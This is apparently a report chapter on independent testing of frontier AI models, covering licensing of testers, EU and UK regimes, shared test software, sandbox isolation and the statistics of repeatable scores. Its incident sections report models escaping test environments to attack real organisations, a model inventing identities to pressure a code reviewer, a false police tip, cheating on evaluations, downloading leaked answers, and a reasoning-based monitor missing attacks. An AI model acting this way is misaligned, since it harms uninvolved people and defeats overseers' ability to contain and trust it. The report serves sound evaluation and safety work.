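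The national bill would put the state laws at risk if it passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and names Illinois SB 315 as a target. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a similar override, lasting three years, in the June draft. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard because differing state rules are costly for small companies. The national bill is stronger on audits than the Illinois law, so losing the state laws would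 be tolerable if Congress kept the licensing provisions, but not if it removed them and kept the override.

### Europe, the UK and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act separates general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable models, the main text on outside testers is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

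Signatories to the Code agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find one. Evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience of testing models, and proper information security, but the company, rather than a public authority, decides who meets these conditions.

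Under the Code, evaluations should also be reproducible. A company can support this by having a third party repeat the work, or by giving the EU's AI Office the test data, code and elicitation methods. An authority with those materials could check a tester's work without approving the tester first.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents don't show whether the company complies or when the model may pose a systemic risk. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act leaves the choice of experts and the terms of their access to implementing rules. Unlike the American laws and bills described above, the Act lets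 a public authority choose the tester.

The EU uses notified bodies to check some high-risk AI systems. These are organisations that a national authority has assessed and designated, and they must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. An authority can restrict or withdraw their designation. Companies assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including hiring software. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems, including some face-recognition software, and AI in products like medical devices, which often need outside certification anyway. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. Even after the rules apply, the EU will not formally approve testers of models that might help with a cyberattack.

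The UK and Singapore have encouraged a testing market without licensing testers. In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government preferred to build up a profession, beginning with a code of ethics and a skills framework, before accrediting firms. The same year, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation set up a sandbox that pairs companies using generative AI with specialist testers. Both efforts may produce better testers in time, but neither yet gives a company proof that a particular tester is competent.

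### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licence for models. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of regulation.

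The accord could bring outsiders into more companies sooner than any of the statutes, since the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. But because it is voluntary, no law punishes a signatory for choosing a weak auditor or for dropping a good one after an unwelcome report. Government testing before release avoids that problem if the government's testers are skilled enough and free enough to report bad news. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected the capacity and independence of the federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

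### Whether governments should license testers

The simplest argument for licensing is that anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor. A company's customers cannot easily tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and the company may not want them to. Under Illinois law, a developer could hire a firm with only one contracted safety expert and argue that it had met the competence requirement. A licensing authority would check a firm's staff and methods before it could start testing, and could bar it from testing if its work was poor.

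Licensing would also make it harder to shop for a lenient tester. A developer unhappy with one year's audit can hire someone else the next year, and testers know it. Fathom reports that Anthropic's proposed framework calls for licensing and safeguards against this, whereas OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditor. Fathom rightly considers OpenAI's version the weakest on this point, although Fathom has a stake in the model it promotes.

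A licence only sets a minimum standard, however. The FRONTIER Act would let a very large developer choose among the licensed IVOs, and the most lenient of them might get the most work. The bill's rule that reports go straight to the government would help, because the government would already have a bad report when the developer changed IVOs. It would help more if someone other than the developer assigned the tester, for example through a pooled fund.

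The usual objection to licensing is capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without sound institutional design leave oversight open to capture. California's working groups, for example, must include engineers from AI companies. Standards need input from people who know how the models work, but those engineers will help set the terms on which outsiders inspect their employers. A licence can also protect the testers who hold one from competition. If only two or three organisations had licences, officials would hesitate to revoke one because developers might then be unable to meet a legal duty.

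The shortage of testing bodies makes this more likely. A strict rule on independence could exclude many of those that know the most, because they rely on developers for access or income. The FRONTIER Act in effect allows for a shortage. Its assessment duty would not begin until a year after the government first licensed an IVO with room to take on work, so if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill would also let IVOs subcontract specialised work, which should help small expert groups that could not manage a whole assessment.

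The lack of validated methods is the most serious difficulty. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Read literally, this standard would exclude every applicant, because nobody can show that today's tests establish that a model has reached those levels. If officials read it loosely enough to license someone, the licence would imply more confidence in the methods than the evidence supports. It would be more honest to license testers for narrower tasks, such as measuring how well a model completes a defined set of hacking tasks.

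Kalkar and colleagues also object that current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, which Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They point out that the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an independent check. Connecticut's pilot is broader, since it covers personal injury, property damage and privacy. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms. The objection is a good reason to check more than frontier models, but not a reason to leave the testers of frontier models unlicensed. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on how businesses use AI, so a state could still require an independent check of hiring software.

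## Shared test suites, software and isolated test environments

A body that won a licence under the FRONTIER Act, or a place in Connecticut's pilot, would still need tasks to set the model, software to run them, a way to score the answers, a lot of computing power, and somewhere for the model to run commands without harming anyone. Few small testers can build all of this, so many borrow from larger ones. This saves months of work, but a fault in a borrowed part can affect everyone who uses it. In 2026, faults in one supplier's test environments let two companies' models break into real computer systems.

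### The parts of a test facility

A hacking task usually consists of written instructions, a small simulated network with something hidden in it, and a rule for deciding whether the model has found it. A test suite is a collection of such tasks. The harness passes the instructions to the model, which normally runs on its developer's servers, and carries out any commands in the model's reply inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A scoring program then checks the result, and the harness logs the whole exchange.

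In 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for this work, free of charge. Inspect has ready-made components for prompting a model, giving it tools and having another model grade its answers, and outsiders can write extensions. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, by Inspect's creator JJ Allaire, then introduced a collection of dozens of ready-made tests that AISI had assembled with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection has since grown to more than 200 tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, software that also comes with many public tests installed. The International Network advises new testers to begin by surveying collections like these and to read individual tasks before relying on them.

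Sandboxes matter most when a model can run commands. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes keeping Inspect outside the sandbox and sending commands in, so that the model's code does not run alongside the software that records the test. Testers decide which tools the model gets, how hard it should be for the model to break out into the computer running the sandbox, and which other systems it can reach over a network. A light sandbox is enough for a harmless coding task, but AISI recommends a complete virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for risky ones.

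In June 2026 AISI also published an *Engineering Playbook* on the less visible parts of its facility. One is a service that routes researchers' calls to companies' models, which lets the institute audit the calls and control the cost. Others are the machines and data researchers use, and the supercomputing needed to run the largest open-weight models.

Even with shared equipment, a tester needs the developer's consent, and possibly a government's, to access a closed model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country relying on other people's technology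 could not assume such access was permanent.

### What sharing saves and what it risks

Apollo Research abandoned its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and AISI helped Apollo, METR and CAISI adopt its sandboxing tools. These accounts come from AISI, which wants people to use its software, but a tester is unlikely to abandon a working system of its own without good reason.

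Sharing could also make testers easier to check. An accreditation assessor who already knew Inspect could focus on how each laboratory had set it up, and another tester could rerun a test from the same files without first rebuilding the software.

Testing bodies that share software can all make the same mistake. If a widely used scoring program marked wrong answers as correct, a proficiency test would not expose the fault unless at least one participant used different software.

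A similar problem has already occurred with test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran hacking tests in environments supplied by Irregular, and both later learned that models in those tests could reach the internet when they should not have been able to. In OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). Irregular had also worked with AISI on the study of token budgets. Because there are so few specialist suppliers, one supplier's error can affect several organisations that people would expect to check one another.

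Open software reduces this risk because any user can read the code and report a fault. But the code does not show how a particular tester has connected its machines or worded its instructions, and most of the errors behind the incidents of 2026 were in those connections or instructions.

A shared collection also influences what testers choose to measure. A small tester with 200 ready-made tests has a strong incentive to run a few of them, even if none quite fits the question it has to answer. The International Network warns that automated scoring draws testers towards abilities that a machine can grade easily. Software can't easily score a test of whether a novice could carry out an attack with a model's help.

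### Public and private tests

Anyone can read a public test, find errors in its answer key and run it on another model. But developers collect training text from the internet, so a model may have seen the questions or answers before the test. This problem, which researchers call contamination, makes a score a less reliable guide to how the model will handle new problems.

Some test authors put a "canary string" in their files, an unusual piece of text that helps developers and testers detect whether the test has entered the training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says it is generally difficult to keep anything public out of training data. It recommends that evaluators keep part of each test private and compare the model's scores on the public and private parts. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably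 seen them or very similar ones.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts of a test requires a large private part. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 public tasks and 83 of 100 private ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the gap would be weak evidence. Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, although testers disagree about how much to withhold.

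When a tester runs a private test on a closed model, the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the test stays uncontaminated only if the developer does not keep the questions or train on them. Readers also have to trust that the tester wrote good questions and scored the answers properly. Trusting the tester is harder when a developer paid for the test, as OpenAI did with the mathematics test FrontierMath.

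An independent assessor could inspect private tasks in confidence, as accreditation bodies do with laboratories' confidential records. Testers could also publish old tasks after replacing them, so that outsiders could at least check past results. Both measures would cost money, and writing good replacements takes the same scarce experts as running the tests.

For biological and cyber tests, contamination is a smaller worry than misuse. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information. ISED recommends selective disclosure, in which the amount of detail depends on the audience. For a biological test, the public would learn how experts wrote and validated the questions, and might see some harmless invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the real questions. The model's developer would receive the detailed findings, including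 any ways around its safeguards, so that it could fix the weaknesses.

Withholding dangerous questions is reasonable, but it gives a careless tester a good excuse to hide poor ones, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The arrangement works only if some of the vetted recipients examine the test as well as the results.

### How many tasks are broken

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, sets two requirements for agentic benchmarks, which are test suites in which models use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Task validity means that a model succeeds at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A hacking task lacks this if the target computer has crashed, because even a skilled model would fail. Outcome validity means that the test records a success if and only if the model succeeded. A hacking task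 lacks this if the scoring program accepts a made-up answer.

They found both kinds of fault in well-known suites. TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software faults, ran too few checks and so passed some repairs that did not work. Such errors changed a model's score by up to 100 per cent in relative terms, enough to double it. The paper's checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and what authors should report.

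SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty tasks after human review. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Its screening rejected about 68 per cent of them, often because the description was too vague or the checks would have failed a correct repair, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks. In February 2026 it re-examined 138 of those 500 that its models often failed, and found that about 59 per cent had checks that rejected correct answers. At least 16 per cent of the reviewed suite was therefore faulty. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen tasks or solutions in training, and it stopped recommending the suite.

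These counts cover different things, so they do not add up to a general rate of broken tasks. OpenAI's second audit covered only tasks that models failed, which are the ones people usually check. Developers have a strong reason to investigate tasks that their models fail unfairly, but little reason to investigate unfair passes. Auditing only failures will tend to raise scores over time.

Keeping a test suite private does not in itself make it safer. In spring 2026 Anthropic reviewed the environments it uses to train models, which resemble test tasks, and flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks and loopholes. Reviewers had previously dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. AISI's own suites also have problems, since the cheating it reported occurred in all of its cyber evaluations.

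### Tests that reached real systems

A broken task used to matter mainly because it made the score less accurate. It becomes a safety problem when a model that cannot find the intended solution looks for another one and the test environment does not stop it.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In the worst case, the models obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither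 had noticed the break-in.

All six runs took place in Irregular's environments. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and neither had checked thoroughly enough to find out. The instructions did not limit where the models could search. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and when the models had trouble reaching the fictional target, they attacked the company's site.

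While assembling records for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including one from January that involved a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, saying the models had attacked real systems because they took them for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. When its researchers replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and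 their habit of interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Closing the connection would have solved most of the problem under the July explanation, but the September one implies that testers should expect a model to exploit the next gap too.

AISI's incident had a different cause, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Real attackers can download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under similar conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, so it went out of bounds about one time in five. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the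 code. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI gave several reasons. It had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because Mythos 5 acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, and no model tried to break out of it.

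Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test that was not about hacking. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the detectives.

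| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Assembling records for METR |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's exercise | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | A security alert about outgoing data |
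| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic's wider review of its tests |

AISI noticed within days because its security team was monitoring outgoing traffic, though that monitoring was not designed for tests. The other discoveries depended on people reading old records. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, who called the whole delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If the false tip had got past the spam filter, it could have misled a murder inquiry for more than two months.

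### What changed, and what isolation has to achieve

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and then wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks them to run these tests without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox before starting, under close human supervision. They are also asked to confirm that every task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to go outside the test's limits.

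One rule is that testers should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. A claim about access can turn out to be false, as it did in Irregular's environment, and the model can then treat a real system as part of the test. An instruction still applies if the environment is connected to the internet by mistake.

In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Its new blocking tools had stopped all the reported cases when it tested them, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

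AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and changing how it designed them. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which was previously standard in these exercises. AISI, a national institute with its own security team, needed about two months to complete what it called the first phase of this work, and a small nonprofit would probably need longer.

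Monitoring alone would not have been enough. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. Those that blocked actions during a run reliably caught the incidents, but one that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Newer models are only a partial answer. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors did so about 30 per cent of the time.

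AISI (2026) therefore concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to give models few permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

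Isolation also has to keep test runs separate from one another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. This made the incident worse and damaged the measurement. A tester who counts successes over 122 runs usually assumes that each run starts afresh, and the resulting confidence intervals are unreliable if one run can help the next.

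Information can also leak into a sandbox. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of the people involved and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell who is testing it may behave differently.

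### The cost of a sealed environment

Isolating a test makes it less realistic. Two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened network, an elaborate simulation, in every completed run. But Help Net Security reported that the network had no security staff to notice and respond to an attack, and that AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation. Both made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the neglected old systems that attackers look for in a real company, which may have made the attack harder. Nobody can say which effect was larger, so the result is a poor guide to how the models would do against a particular company.

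Some abilities are almost impossible to test offline. To do research on the web, a model has to deal with pages that change, links that fail and sites that block access. After Anthropic cut off internet access, it dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Its new scores on the tests it moved may no longer be comparable with its old scores or with other companies' scores.

A tester can copy websites into the sandbox, but the copies have to work. If the machine has a live internet connection, the copies are safe only as long as the model stays on them. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

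Sealed tests also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. If a model attacks a simulated person, its developer can reply that the model knew the person was not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that excuse by replaying AISI's incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count undesired behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

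Sealed tests can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting real projects at risk. AISI has built a simulation of an attack on public software, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out the attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulation cannot establish how often the model would do the same outside the test, but a tester does not need that figure to warn a developer.

For most questions, then, sealed tests are worth the loss of realism, as long as the report states that loss. The exceptions are tests in which the open internet is part of what the tester wants to measure. Anthropic may allow these if it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds, and AISI is building finer controls that would let models reach some outside systems but not others. Either approach needs people to watch each test as it runs, which can take more than a day. A tester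 with a handful of staff would do better to keep its tests sealed and accept that it cannot answer some questions.

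## Experiments on whether a test result can be repeated

A sealed sandbox protects outsiders from a test but does not guarantee a repeatable score. Even when testers change nothing, scores move by a few points from one run to the next. They can move much further when a second team words the instructions differently, uses another harness or allows more tokens. Researchers measured most of these effects in 2025 and 2026, usually on coding tasks, which are easy to score by computer.

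### Identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and harness ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the agents then tried different solutions.

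The average does not show how much results on a single task vary between attempts. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once, but only 15.5 per cent every time. The 52.9 per cent figure matters more to a tester worried about misuse, since an attacker can usually try again, while the 15.5 per cent figure matters more to a company that wants the model to work unattended.

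An agent's average score over many tasks varies less between runs than its score on a single task. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.6 to 3.9 points for an agent's overall score, but 6.9 to 13.2 points for the same agent on a single task. The ranking of the agents barely changed. Tests of dangerous abilities sometimes depend on a single simulated network, so their results may also vary widely between runs.

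Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in much more depth. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The results of identical runs typically varied by more than the gap between the average results of the best and worst pairings. With only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

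By a standard approximation, a tester who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two set-ups should run each about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² times. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each set-up and a 1-point difference takes 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell apart the ones they compared. A tester with four days before a release can seldom do that many runs, and should not claim to have found small differences.

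### Working out the margin of error

Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 independent tasks, or 70 per cent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

If a model scores 70 per cent on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.2 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, either way, from roughly 64 to 76 per cent. If a second team gets 76 per cent on its own 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two results is √(0.032² + 0.030²), or about 4.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more about 18 per cent of the time, so the two results are not clearly different.

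The teams can learn more if they ran the same 200 tasks, because they can compare outcomes task by task. Suppose they disagree on 26 tasks, with only the second team's run succeeding on 19 and only the first team's on 7. If the two set-ups were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The 6-point gap would then be fairly good evidence that the set-ups differ. Others can make this comparison only if testers publish the result for each task as well as the overall percentage.

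NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, introduces AI 800-3, a publication that separates two things a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always solved the same 140 tasks and always failed the other 60, every rerun would give exactly 70 per cent, but 200 new tasks of the same kind could easily give 65 or 75. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about hacking in general needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy. Rerunning the old tasks reduces only the error from chance between runs.

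The interval is wider still when tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 groups of ten, each group built around one simulated network, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3. A model that solves one task in a group is then more likely to solve the others, so each extra task adds less information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

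Dividing 200 by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 54 independent tasks. The standard error rises to about 6.2 points and the interval to about 12 points either way, so the 70 per cent could reflect a true rate from 58 to 82 per cent. Testers rarely know the correlation, but they can estimate its effect by resampling. AISI put error bands on its cyber results by drawing random samples of its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. The bands extended very far upward for two recent models that solved nearly all of the longest tasks, because the suite had no harder tasks to show where they would start to fail.

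Testers often hope to see no harmful behaviour at all. If a model did something harmful in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no harm in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but doesn't rule out lower rates. At just under 1 per cent, a million similar uses would produce nearly 10,000 harmful acts. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, with the same correlation of 0.3, the effective sample would be about 81 runs and the upper limit nearly 4 per cent.

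### The wording of the prompt

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, and also ran it with five paraphrases of the instructions. Many models did worse on the paraphrases, though how much worse varied widely. Most models were less affected when the researchers made a fifth of the tool calls fail or renamed the data fields.

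Their measure probably understates the problem for testers. It divides a model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its original accuracy and caps the result at 1, so a paraphrase that raises the score counts as no change. That makes sense for a company worried that its product will break when customers phrase things differently, but a testing body should worry just as much about a paraphrase that reveals an ability the original wording missed.

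Prompts can also change how models compare. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 customer-service tasks and found that adding worked examples to the prompt widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three. But the score of one unchanged set-up rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun. A test this small can't separate the effect of the wording from chance.

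### The harness and the budget

People who want testers to disclose their harnesses can point to large differences in scores between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro coding tasks under a standard harness and 55.4 per cent under Claude Code. But most such comparisons come from a single run of each combination of model and harness, so part of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

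*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and added the missing control by rerunning many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13 per cent, both when the harness was switched and when the same harness was run again. Averaged over four models on a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other.

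Scores did differ for some combinations of model and harness. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. On the hardest tasks, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester therefore cannot assume that the best harness for one model will suit another.

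A harness can change a model's score by several points while explaining very little of the variance in success and failure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that, across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32 per cent of this variance, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness only 0.3 per cent. Yet one of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. If two harnesses each solve about half the tasks, a 6-point gap between them accounts for less than 0.4 per cent of the variance.

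The effect of the harness also depends on the type of test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different harnesses, with 1 meaning close agreement. The result was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (range 0.004 to 0.577). Most of the detailed evidence on harnesses comes from coding, so testers of other abilities should not assume that the small average effects found there apply to their own tests.

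Token budgets have a clearer effect. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models on its cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the upward trend in horizons over the past year about 60 per cent steeper. Two competent institutes with different budgets could therefore disagree about what models can do and how fast they are improving. More tokens do not always help. For example, on a test of health advice, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

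Repeating a test requires matching more than the number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the method behind these findings, let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and replaced earlier parts of long runs with summaries. A second team that gave the model the same number of tokens but accepted only one answer would be running a harder test.

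### Graders and hosted models

An automated grader can add random error by marking the same answer differently on different days, but this may be the smaller source of variation. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one test five times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. About 60 per cent of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed a formal check, not from the AI judge's marks.

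Consistent errors are more dangerous, because repeating the test does not reveal them. Suppose a grader fails 10 per cent of correct answers and passes 5 per cent of wrong ones. A model with a true success rate of 70 per cent would average 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 64.5 per cent, however many times the tester ran it. If the tester knows the two error rates, it can work backwards to 70 per cent. People have to check a sample of the grader's marks to learn those rates, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. A grader that makes no mistakes on 50 checked answers could still be wrong on almost 6 per cent of all answers.

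Errors in an answer key can make a model look overconfident as well as less accurate, because the key marks some of its confident, correct answers wrong. Researchers had already found faults in 24 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, accuracy rose and many models looked less overconfident.

Silent changes to a hosted model are harder to study, because often only the host knows about them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each agent and the name of each model, but they had no record of which build of the model the hosting service chose to run. Their results therefore include the effect of anything the service changed over several days. Rerunning the agents' finished code gave almost the same score, so almost all the variation came from the agents, the models or the hosting rather than the scoring.

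Hosting cannot explain all of the variation. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own machines, and one model still passed 15 of the 45 hardest tasks in one run and 13 in the next. To detect an unannounced change by the host, a tester could run an old model on its own machines alongside each hosted test. If the old model's score holds steady while the hosted model's score drops by more than chance would explain, the tester has reason to suspect that the host changed something.

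### Leaked answers and models that recognise a test

Liu and Han at first let their agents use the web. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are online, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded them in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A team that left web access on could report a much higher score for the same model, and could repeat that score reliably.

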